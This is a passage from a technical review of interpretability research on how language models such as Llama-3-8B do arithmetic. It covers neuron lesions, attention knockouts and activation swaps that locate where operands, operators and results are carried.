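Their work also casts some doubt on how to label a neuron. When they applied the matching method of Nikankin and colleagues to their own rules, it labeled only 66 of the 320 neurons. Their rules covered only digits of the result, so we would expect a figure below 91%. Still, the classifier predicted those digits from the same neurons with over 90% accuracy. This suggests that the problems that excite a neuron most don't fully show what it does.

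*Modular Arithmetic* reports a similar division by digit, based on swapping activations rather than deleting neurons. For each neuron in the layers after the operands arrive, the researchers measured how well its activation distinguished one digit sum, such as 7 + 1 in the ones place, from the others. From the neurons that did this well, they formed a group each for the ones, tens and hundreds. Then they ran "123 + 456 =" (579) but replaced one group's activations at the equals sign with those from "123 + 562 =" (685). If the group for the ones place works independently, swapping its activations should change the answer to 575.

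Llama-3-8B gave the intended hybrid in 51% of additions for the ones group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups did not seem to handle carrying. Moving the ones group from "347 + 415 =", where 7 + 5 carries a 1, into "347 + 231 =" raised the probability of 572, which has the new ones digit without the carry, far more than that of 582, which has both.

On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these groups, so a swap can replace a large part of what the layer contributes. The design also can't distinguish neurons that carry operands from neurons that carry results. If only the second operand differs between the two problems, changing its ones digit also changes the sum's ones digit, so the hybrid would appear whether the neurons carried the operand's digit or the sum's.

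For operators, the researchers compared the top 100 neurons in each layer for addition with the top 100 for subtraction. Between 9% and 20% were the same, depending on the digit, and they concluded that the two sets are mostly distinct. But each layer has roughly 14,000 neurons, so two random sets of 100 would share less than 1%, and the overlap is well above chance. The overlap also doesn't show whether the model could still subtract if the addition neurons were deleted.

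### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

The smallest set comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The paper found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. It does the addition with the same machinery it uses for "6 + 8 =".

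To locate the addition, they searched the residual stream at the last token for subspaces of at most 16 dimensions that each controlled a single quantity. If a subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from a question about October into a question about April should make the model count from October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, this worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. Both inputs were therefore already at the last token before layer 18's neurons acted on them.

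Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors pointed strongly into the answer subspace for addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When only these 28 were kept and the rest of the layer was set to zero, accuracy was 86%.

For the second figure, the researchers removed the other neurons only from layer 18 and left all the attention heads and the MLPs of the other 31 layers in place. The result shows that layer 18 contributes to addition almost entirely through these 28 neurons, not that 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the 9 points lost came from sums with two large operands, so the selection probably missed some neurons that matter for large numbers.

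The 28 neurons respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds similarly to 4, 14 and 24. Together, the neurons with the same period write a vector whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Zeroing just those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 and 15.

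Neurons in Llama models can multiply, which helps to explain how they combine two operands. Each has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

where h is the vector at the current position and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In questions about times of day, one of the 28 neurons had a first factor that responded when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and a second that responded when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Both are active for "six hours after 15:00". About 17 of the 28 split the work this way in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In plain addition, all of them used both factors to read both operands.

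These neurons hold a procedure for adding that isn't specific to one operand or to the plus sign. They handle sums across the whole range from 1 + 1 to 100 + 100, as well as questions about months that contain no plus sign. The study didn't include questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", so it's unclear whether the same neurons also subtract.

### One set for symbols, words and code

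The July 2026 study *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* extends the point to other ways of posing a problem. It ranked neurons at the last token in three Llama-3 models, separately for problems in symbols, words and Python code. The shared set consisted of the neurons that ranked near the top for all three forms.

A keep-only test replaced the activation of every MLP neuron outside the shared set with its average from layer 16 onwards, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, performance approached that of the full model with a shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. For multiplication and division, it recovered more gradually. The matching knockout test replaced only the shared neurons' activations with their averages. Performance fell quickly as the set grew, while replacing random sets of the same size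 made little difference.

The researchers also tried to repair failures. For problems that the model solved as code but not in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With sets drawn from about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons and that failures come from how those neurons are activated. A simpler possibility is that the neurons in the successful run already carry the answer by these layers, so copying their activations could supply a correct result without repairing the calculation.

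The form-invariance study's labels for the shared neurons provide the most useful numbers on the question of storage. For addition in symbols in Llama-3-8B, 1,813 labels concerned the result, such as its digits, range or remainder, while 406 concerned a single operand and 85 concerned both. (One neuron can have several labels.) No neuron was labeled as responding to an exact operand value. There was one such label in code and three in word problems.

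A neuron that responds only when an operand is 7 would be a good candidate for storing that 7, but there seem to be hardly any such neurons at the answer position. The selection method ranks neurons by their effect on the answer, so it favours neurons that respond to results. But neurons that held the operands needed for that answer should have affected it too.

### What a lesion at the equals sign leaves behind

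All the deletions in these arithmetic studies left attention running. The first keep-only test by Nikankin and colleagues averaged out many heads, but it spared the ones that bring the operands and operator to the equals sign. The neurons under study therefore received their usual inputs.

Suppose one neuron at the equals sign adds a vector v whenever the first operand is even. Deleting the neuron removes v, which may worsen answers to problems beginning with 226 but not those beginning with 227. But everything attention delivered is still in the residual stream, and the 226 is still at its own position. The model's weights stored a rule about even numbers, which the neuron applied to a number from the prompt.

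If removing neurons at the answer position impairs the model on some operands and not others, that is weak evidence that the neurons stored those operands, because they may only have used them. Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence that the neurons use the operands, because they could change the inputs at the last token before the 28 neurons had acted. A more direct test would be to delete the neurons and check whether a probe can still read both operands at that token.

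The fall from 95% to 24% after the lesions is hard to reconcile with the pure routing account. The lesion results fit the route-then-compute account, since the operands still arrive and addition fails for operands of all kinds. The bag of heuristics also retains part of the stored account, because its rules are fragments of arithmetic knowledge held in the weights.

This evidence is incomplete because the neuron searches covered only the middle and later layers, and mostly the last token. Nikankin and colleagues saw an effect from the first MLP at the operand and operator positions, but they did not break it down into individual neurons.

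### Neurons for Obama and Paris

Outside arithmetic, there is better evidence that altering a neuron can remove specific content. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons tied to a single person, place or other named thing. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", an old idea in neuroscience of a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 popular entities. At the last token of each name, they looked for the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation across prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these top neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

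They then multiplied the chosen neuron's activation by a factor α. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the neuron, and a negative factor reverses the vector it writes. With α at −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By the researchers' criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a selective effect like this.

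The reverse experiment worked too. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave the X the average vector of many entities, and switched on the neuron for the missing name. On questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably inflates the 63% somewhat.

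Unlike the arithmetic neurons, these neurons act at the position of the name, mostly before attention has carried anything about the entity to the end of the question. If the Obama neuron writes the wrong thing there, attention will move a damaged vector, and later neurons will receive little usable information. Another difference is that weights can store facts about Obama, but not the first operand of a particular sum.

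The researchers' word "amnesia" may overstate the evidence. A factor of −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it, which could disrupt recall even if the model could do without the neuron. The causal effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tested, and earlier claims about "knowledge neurons" for single facts are disputed.

Some of the neurons may be tied to a word more than to an entity. In the researchers' list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. But the neurons do not depend on one exact string of tokens, since most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and names for Paris in several languages also shared one.

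The same procedure could be applied to numbers. An experimenter would look in the early layers for a neuron that responds steadily to 7, reverse it, and check whether the model fails on "7 + 5 =" but still completes "9 + 5 =" correctly. The entities that Yona and colleagues studied include one called "19", and its top neuron, in layer 0, did not pass their test. This single case is weak evidence, especially as the prompts did not involve sums. The periodic neurons that Gould and colleagues found suggest that reversing a neuron for 7 would also affect other numbers.

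### Are single neurons the right unit?

All these studies assume that a single neuron is a sensible unit to delete, even though many neurons seem to mix unrelated features. Du and colleagues suspected such mixing after they deleted the neurons for one digit and the model got slightly worse at sums without that digit.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that the problem is much smaller than it looks. The essay reports a preliminary audit of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction is a pole. According to the passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood.

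Cammarata's explanation is that neurons generalise in ways people fail to recognise. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as an arbitrary mixture, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. In a language model, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

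He also went back to GPT-2 XL, an older model in which he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tools have changed, and the standard for what counts as one meaning may have changed too.

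Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to that standard. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several examples still look mixed to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that a description of each neuron may be incomplete, and that separate descriptions would not reveal everything neurons can do in combination.

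The arithmetic results support the point about combinations. "Results between 150 and 180" is a clear description of a neuron, but it doesn't show that the neuron takes part in computing 158 rather than 171. Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, lesions will still have to remove sets of neurons, and the choice of set will matter. If a high share of neurons had only one function, those lesions would be easier to interpret because they would cause less unrelated damage.

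Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* how many neurons a task needs, regardless of what each one means. On a grammar test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons were enough for almost the full effect, and replacing those neurons' activations with averages removed almost all of it. The main alternative to neurons is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break a model's activations down into more interpretable features. Circuits built from these features were no smaller.

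Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, which sums the neurons' contributions. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons' own activations.

Arora and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed when they ranked neurons. A neuron that matters only because it changes where a head attends would get no credit, so their circuits may leave out neurons that help with routing.

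They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". From 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and grouped them, including one group for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, so it still performed the operation, but on a different input. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in the capital group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. In the Dallas example, it still got from Dallas to Texas but no longer took the step to Austin.

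## What happens when attention is blocked or heads are removed

Deleting neurons at the equals sign leaves the operands where attention has moved them. Other experiments keep all the neurons and disrupt attention instead, either by blocking it between positions or by removing whole heads. In Llama-3-8B, both methods suggest that a few heads in two neighbouring layers bring in the operands. The evidence about the operator is more limited, partly because of how researchers set up their experiments.

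### How to run a knockout

An attention knockout can test whether a model needs direct attention from the equals sign to the 7 to answer "7 + 5 =". As *Back to the Question* (2026) describes, the experimenter picks some layers and, in every head of those layers, masks the link from the equals sign (the target) to the 7 (the source) before the softmax, leaving the model's parameters and all other links unchanged. The experimenter then tests the model on many problems that it normally gets right and counts how many it still gets right.

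The choice of layers matters because the information may have moved before the blocked layer. If attention moved information about the 7 to the equals sign in layer 10, blocking the link between them in layer 15 may do nothing. Geva and colleagues list this leakage as a limitation of the method, and they blocked several layers at once because of it. But blocking more layers also disturbs the model more, so accuracy may drop for reasons that have little to do with the 7. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore adds controls that block other kinds of links in the same layers.

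Information can also reach the answer position indirectly, through intermediate tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked the answer position of a vision-language model from attending to the question in every layer, and accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. The answer position could still attend to tokens after the question, which had themselves attended to it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows the effect more clearly in a task where a model needed information from an earlier token to pick the right letter from an image. Blocking the final token from attending to that earlier token left 99.7% of answers unchanged, and blocking the tokens in between from attending to it left 90.6% unchanged. Testing only one route at a time would have suggested that neither mattered much, but blocking both left only 25.3% of answers unchanged.

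In their study of arithmetic, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked operands and operators together. An experimenter could separate the two in "7 + 5 =" by blocking attention from the equals sign to the 7, the plus sign and the 5, one at a time. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) does something similar for factual questions. It separately blocks the subject of the question and the words that express the relation, and finds that both links matter in layers 10 to 20.

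### Keeping the tokens apart

Mamidanna and colleagues tested how long Llama-3-8B could go without communication between tokens, and how little communication it needed after that. Their main task was A + B + C with numbers from 0 to 100, which the intact model gets right 99.4% of the time.

To delay communication between tokens, the researchers first blocked attention in the early layers, leaving each token only itself and the start marker. The model failed completely. Early attention is evidently essential, but what it does may not depend on the particular numbers. The researchers therefore let the early layers run and then replaced each token's vector with its average over problems of the same form with the same token in that position. The averaged vector at each number keeps that number but loses all information about the others, and the one at the equals sign loses information about all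 three.

Delaying communication like this for 15 layers did little harm, but performance collapsed when the delay was 16 layers. The layers are numbered from 0, so attention has to start moving information from the numbers to the equals sign by layer 15.

The researchers then restricted attention after the delay, letting every token except the last attend only to itself and the start marker from layer 15 on. This did not hurt performance. Next they restricted the last token in the same way, starting with the top layer and working down. Performance stayed high as long as the last token could attend to the other tokens in layers 15 and 16. All the information specific to the three numbers can therefore reach the last token in two of the model's 32 layers.

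Another experiment blocked attention in one layer at a time in the unaltered model, so that the last token could read only itself and the start marker. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Leakage can't have been a serious problem here, since blocking a single layer was enough to cause these drops.

Layer 13 also mattered for problems that begin with a subtraction, such as A − B − C, even though the pared-down model has no number-specific communication in that layer and still solves 99.5% of the A − B − C problems that the full model gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues leave this unexplained, but layer 13 may deliver information about the minus sign. They averaged over problems with the same operators, so the averaged vector at the equals sign would still contain that information, whereas a knockout would remove it.

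The two-layer transfer doesn't work for every model or prompt format. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, it has to start earlier and takes seven or eight layers, and even then the pared-down models solve only 62% and 65% of the additions that the full models get right. In Llama-3-8B, the pared-down model handles "The sum of 7 and 5 is" perfectly, but it solves at most 2% of sums written as Python code or as word problems about cookies. The study of arithmetic neurons across formats found that Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for symbols, words and code, so the formats may differ more in how the numbers reach the last token than in how the model adds them.

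### An operand, an operator or a result

Knocking out attention between two positions shows that the model needs information passed between them, but not what that information is. In "7 + 5 =", the position of the 5 could pass on the 5 itself, the plus sign (which an earlier layer may have copied there) or the finished sum, 12.

Because the pared-down model uses averages, the position of the second number never receives anything specific to the first, so it can't be passing on their sum. The full model might sometimes add the two numbers there, but it doesn't need to. Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after identifying the heads that bring the operands and the operator to the equals sign. They cut all earlier attention into the position that each head reads, and performance didn't change. This means that the information these heads need from the position of the 5 depends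 only on the 5.

The information an attention link carries may include a good deal that neurons have added. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the first MLP of Llama-3-8B, where about 1% of the neurons are enough for the arithmetic. One responds to numbers near 170 (or 17), another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. All three would presumably be active at the token 168, and a head reading that position would pick up what they wrote. Blocking the link would also remove their contribution.

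The evidence is less clear for operators. Because Mamidanna and colleagues kept the operators fixed when averaging, the equals sign could retain any information about the plus sign from the first 15 layers. Their finding that communication between tokens can be delayed until layer 15 therefore applies only to operands. Nikankin and colleagues found a head in layer 2 that attends from the equals sign to the operator, long before the operand heads in layers 15 and 16. If this head carries information about the plus sign, averaging would have preserved that information. Losing it might also be one reason the model failed when all early attention was blocked.

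However, Mamidanna and colleagues single out layers 13, 15 and 16 in their single-layer knockouts and don't mention layer 2. If the operator arrives in layer 2, the model may have another way of getting it when that layer is knocked out, perhaps through the position of the second operand. Blocking only the attention from the equals sign to the plus sign, first in layer 2 and then in wider ranges of layers, would help show whether it does.

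### Switching attention off after a given layer

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, tested the same model with a coarser method than blocking links. Yan set the output of every attention block to zero, at every position, from a chosen layer to the top, and left the MLPs running. The problems were additions of two numbers up to 999, with sums between 200 and 999.

When attention was switched off starting at layer 17, the model still solved at least 99.9% of the problems it normally got right. When the switch-off started at layer 16, accuracy fell to about zero. (Yan's results table lists these layers as 18 and 17, apparently because it counts from 1.) The last attention layer the model needs is therefore layer 16, as in the study by Mamidanna and colleagues. The 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B are just after this, in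 layer 18.

The agreement is reassuring because the two interventions are very different. Yan left the early layers alone, so we can't tell from that experiment when the transfer begins. Mamidanna and colleagues located both its beginning and its end, but only after replacing much of the model's early activity with averages. In the later layers, they still let the last token attend to itself and the start marker, while Yan removed that attention too.

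This last difference seems puzzling, since Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to the start marker severely hurt performance. The reason may be that masking the marker shifts a head's attention to other tokens, whereas setting a head's output to zero only removes its contribution. Or the marker may matter mainly in the early layers, which Yan left intact.

Yan's method also turns off attention in the later layers, so they cannot make up for the loss of layer 16. In the single-layer knockouts, attention in the later layers still worked, which may be why two tasks survived the loss of layer 16.

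In principle, the boundary applies to operators as well. If attention after layer 16 is unnecessary, any information the last token needs about the plus sign must have reached it by then. But Yan's test used only addition problems, so a model that added by default would also have passed.

The boundary may also be later for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues needed only six attention heads to reproduce most of Llama-3-8B's performance on addition, subtraction or division, but 20 for multiplication. Five of those 20 are in layers 17 to 22. Mamidanna and colleagues' pared-down model, which allows no transfer after layer 16, solves 85% of the two-number additions that the full model gets right, but only 71% of the multiplications. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure for multiplication is 50%.

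### The heads that fetch the operands

Most of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3-8B are not needed for addition. Mamidanna and colleagues removed these heads one at a time from their pared-down model, each time choosing the head whose removal hurt performance least. The pared-down model still scored 95.5% on A + B + C with 59 heads removed, and 95.0% on A + B − C with 56 removed. Removing 59 of the 64 heads from the full model left accuracy on A + B + C at 98.8%.

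Among the five remaining heads, head 21 in layer 16 attends from the last token to the first number, head 13 in layer 15 to the second, and head 3 in layer 15 to the third. Removing the five cumulatively from the full model lowered accuracy to 90.6%, 54.8%, 6.6%, 2.0% and 0.8%. The largest drop, from 54.8% to 6.6%, came when the head for the second number was removed. Because the removals were cumulative, these figures don't show how much damage removing each head alone would do.

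Nikankin and colleagues had already found the heads for the first and second numbers by a different method. Both heads matter for all four operators, as one would expect if they carry the operands regardless of the operation. The layer 2 head that attends to the operator also matters for all four.

Neither study reports whether removing an operand head hurts some numbers more than others. The routing account predicts that it affects a 7 and a 9 equally. There is some reason to test this, because *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into smaller units and finds that each arithmetic unit moves only certain operands, following rules much like those of the heuristic neurons. A whole head could therefore carry every number while its parts specialise. If deleting one part blocked a 36 but not a 62, attention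 would contain removable parts for particular ranges of values, if not for particular numbers.

Attention heads in an older Llama model specialise in a similar way. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, found that fewer than 5% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B had a marked effect on arithmetic, most of them in layers 12 to 17. Some attended mainly to the numbers and others to the operator, whether a symbol or a word such as "plus". Replacing these heads' outputs with averages reduced accuracy by around 70%, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Given a sentence about a war that lasted 5 years from 1723, the intact model completed the final year as 1728 and the altered model as 1723. This is the kind of error one would expect if attention had failed to move the 5 to where it was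 needed, but a single example can't establish that.

The search Zhang and colleagues used to find these heads also suggests that the operator may affect how attention moves the operands, as well as what neurons do with them afterwards. They replaced a head's output on a sentence like "42 plus 34 is equal to" with its output on "42 nothing 34 is equal to". If a head copied the 42 regardless of context, its output would be the same in both cases and the swap would have no effect. Yet the search found heads that attend to the numbers. If the numbers stayed the same throughout, as in this example, those heads must have behaved differently without the plus, perhaps by attending less to the numbers.

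### Heads tied to one operation

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) removed each of the 1,024 heads of the original Llama-7B in turn by setting its parameters to zero, and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems, with four phrasings for each operation. Removing any one of 976 heads reduced accuracy by at most 2%. Only three heads reduced it by 10% or more, and their effects differed greatly between operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent for those three and for a fourth head that matters for subtraction.

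| Operation | Intact model | Without layer 17, head 22 | Without layer 15, head 9 | Without layer 14, head 19 | Without layer 16, head 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 91.6 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 | 79.1 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 56.9 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 | 47.1 |

Head 19 in layer 14 is the best candidate for a component devoted to one operation. Without it, the model loses almost three quarters of its accuracy on division but only a few points on anything else. Head 22 in layer 17 is less specific, since removing it lowers accuracy on both addition and subtraction. Removing any single head has little effect on multiplication. Yu and Ananiadou also found partly specialised heads in GPT-J, including one whose removal reduced accuracy on subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8% but on addition by only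 three points.

The specialisation also depends on the wording. Removing head 22 lowers subtraction accuracy from 94.4% to 72.3% when averaged over the four phrasings, but from 80.0% to 37.9% when the problem uses a minus sign. Removing head 1 in layer 16 instead does slightly more harm on the minus-sign problems. This suggests that neither head simply holds the operation of subtracting, since such a head should matter about as much for "the difference between" two numbers as for a minus sign.

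Yu and Ananiadou infer that the heads store parameters for memorised one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7, because removing a head does about the same proportional damage to problems with one, two or three digits, and to steps with and without a carry. But losing an operand would produce the same pattern, since a model without access to one of the numbers would fail with or without a carry.

Their follow-up suggests that head 22 works through neurons. For "3 + 5 =", they found three neurons in later layers whose output vectors promote the token "8". When they removed the head, the strongest neuron's activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95, and the other two also dropped sharply. They then left the head in place and, for each one-digit addition or subtraction, zeroed the 99 later neurons most affected by its removal. The model got every problem wrong. Removing the head therefore leaves the neurons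 that promote the answer in place but removes the input that activates them.

The division head is a small, fixed set of weights, and deleting it impairs division far more than the other operations. The head isn't made of neurons, but on the stored account, removing a set of operator neurons should have much the same effect. This damage doesn't show that the head contains the operation, though. The head might carry the division sign to the last token, or it might carry operands but attend to them only when the problem is a division. It might also transform what it carries, as the successor heads do.

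Heads that serve only one operation are hard to find in Llama-3-8B. Nikankin and colleagues list the heads needed for each operator, and every head on the lists for subtraction and division also appears on at least one other list. Only one head, in layer 5, is unique to addition. These lists come from a different model and method than the Llama-7B results, so they don't contradict them, but they do suggest that not every model has a head for a single operation.

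Removing a head eliminates the vector it writes and may also change which tokens later heads attend to. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate these effects. The experimenter records all the attention weights from a run of the intact model, then removes the head and reruns the model with those weights. If this restored the model's ability to divide, the head would have mattered mainly for where later heads attended. If it didn't, later parts of the model would need something in the head's vector. This could be the answer itself, since *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found heads in GPT-J whose output depends on the sum rather than on either operand. To check, an experimenter has to put the head's output from one problem into the model's run on another.

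## What happens when activations are swapped between prompts

Swapping an activation between prompts can show what it carries, because the answer may change to a particular number instead of just becoming wrong. But the activation may have contained either an operand or the finished result. Stolfo and colleagues, who brought this method to arithmetic in 2023, distinguished these with a fixed-result control, in which the two prompts have different operands but the same answer.

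### Operands or a finished result

They gave GPT-J pairs of questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "How much is 20 plus 9?", and swapped the output of one attention block or MLP at one position at a time. Let r be the answer to the question that supplied the output, and r′ the answer to the question that received it. If P is the probability of an answer before the swap and P* its probability afterwards, the indirect effect of component z is

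IE(z) = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

The formula averages the relative gain of the imported answer and the relative loss of the original one. Suppose a swap raises the probability of the imported answer, r, from 2% to 10% and lowers that of the original answer, r′, from 60% to 30%. The gain is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 and the loss is (60 − 30)/30 = 1, so the indirect effect is 2.5.

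When the prompts had different answers, the largest effects at GPT-J's last token came from the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Those MLPs might have been writing the result or only passing on the operands.

The control pairs 14 + 18 with 25 + 7, which both equal 32. Swapping a component that carries only the first operand would turn 14 + 18 into 25 + 18 and move the answer from 32 towards 43. Swapping an MLP that writes 32 should change little, since the answer is the same in both prompts.

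Stolfo and colleagues summed log(IE + 1) over the last-token MLPs in the second half of the network and divided it by the same sum over all MLPs at all positions. In GPT-J, this share fell from 40.2% when the two prompts had different answers to 4.4% when they had the same answer. With matching answers, the last-token MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 14 to 18 instead of layers 19 and 20. The effects of the attention blocks were similar in both conditions and peaked at layer 13. This suggests that the late MLPs write the result and attention carries the operands.

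The comparison has to use shares because, when the answers match, the formula gives smaller raw effects for almost any component, whatever information it carries. If x is the ratio P*/P for the shared answer, the formula reduces to (x − 1)²/(2x), so halving the answer's probability gives an effect of only 0.25.

The late MLPs' share also fell in three other models, from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia-2.8B, from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA-7B, and from 33.5% to 7.4% in Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic. The share was also small when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt (8.7%) or complete a fact (4.2%). Pythia-2.8B solved 0.9% of three-operand questions before it was trained on such questions and 39.7% afterward. The late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7% with this training, which is further evidence that these MLPs matter for calculating.

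The control, in which both prompts have the same answer, does not distinguish a component that carries the result from one that carries both operands. Swapping a component that carries both operands would replace 14 and 18 with 25 and 7, and the model would still answer 32. This is unlikely for a single MLP near layer 20, because the original operands would still be in the residual stream and would conflict with the new ones. In GPT-J, when the two answers matched, swapping MLP outputs in layers 14 to 17 was the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, as expected if the swap mixed the old and new operands.

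Swapping everything at a position can change the answer without showing where the model computed it. Yan copied the last token's entire vector from one addition problem to another in Llama-3-8B. Counting layers from 0, the copied vector never produced the first problem's sum when Yan took it after layer 15 or earlier, and always did after layer 16 or later. Copying the vectors at all the other positions instead worked about 99% of the time in early layers and almost never in later ones. Yan calls the switch between layers 15 and 16 the result-writing boundary. But the 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are in layer 18, so just after layer 16 the last token's vector may contain the two operands and no sum. Copying it would produce the first problem's sum whether it contained that sum or only the operands.

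### Making the moved value do some work

An experimenter can close this gap by choosing prompts in which a moved operand, a moved operator and a moved result would each lead to a different answer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) did something similar outside arithmetic. Each prompt contained a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each language, such as 7 for Spanish. The model had to recognise the passage's language and give its symbol. The language acts like an operand and the table like an operator.

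The table matching languages to symbols differed between prompts. Suppose the experimenter takes an activation from a run on a Spanish passage and inserts it while the model is processing a French one. If the activation carries a finished answer, the model should give the symbol for Spanish from the Spanish prompt's table. If it carries the language, the model should look up Spanish in the French prompt's table and give a symbol that appears nowhere in the Spanish prompt.

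Mazaheri counted how often the model gave this new symbol and subtracted the average rate for the remaining wrong symbols. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, swapping had no clear effect through layer 33, but at layer 36 the difference reached 11 percentage points. This modest effect is hard to explain unless the swap moved an input that later layers could still use.

Most of the information about the language reached the last token through attention. Mazaheri also measured how highly the imported language ranked when decoded from the residual stream a few layers later. At layer 39, swapping the attention output alone produced 85% of the effect of swapping the whole vector, while swapping the MLP output had a small effect in the opposite direction. The attention output also changed about 16 times as much when the question required the language as when the same passage came with an unrelated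 question. So what attention brings to the last token depends on the task as well as the text.

Choosing the wrong baseline can make damage look like transfer. If a swap only destroys the calculation, the model picks at random among the four possible symbols and gives the predicted one a quarter of the time. An undamaged run would hardly ever give that symbol. Comparing these two rates produced six false positives in one of Mazaheri's runs, so the final analysis instead compares how often the model gives the predicted symbol with how often it gives the other wrong ones.

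### Swapping the sign

When Stolfo and colleagues changed only the operator, largely the same last-token blocks mattered as when they changed the operands, and the late MLPs accounted for 31.4% of the total MLP effect.

This experiment has no fixed-result control, which would change the operator while keeping the operands and the result the same. Such a control would be hard to build because addition and subtraction give the same result only when the second operand is 0, and addition and multiplication give the same result for 2 and 2 but for almost no other pair of whole numbers. The late MLPs may therefore have had an effect because the result changed, not because they carry the operator. The case that the attention blocks carry the operator is stronger, because the operand experiment had already shown that these blocks don't behave as if they carry results.

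Baeumel and colleagues swapped only attention outputs in GPT-NeoX-20B, at the last position and one layer at a time. As the model processed "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", they replaced an attention output with the corresponding one from "78 + 93 =" or "78 − 62 =". The swaps indicated that the inputs arrive in layers 12 to 19, whereas the operands became decodable at around layer 21 on average. Operands therefore become decodable somewhat after they have a causal effect, though the lag is much smaller than for the plus sign.

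Swapping in layer 14's output from the subtraction prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer, 140, by more than 30%. This shows only that the model needed that layer's original output, since destroying the output could also lower that probability. To show that the swap transferred subtraction, the probability of 16, the subtraction answer, would also have to rise.

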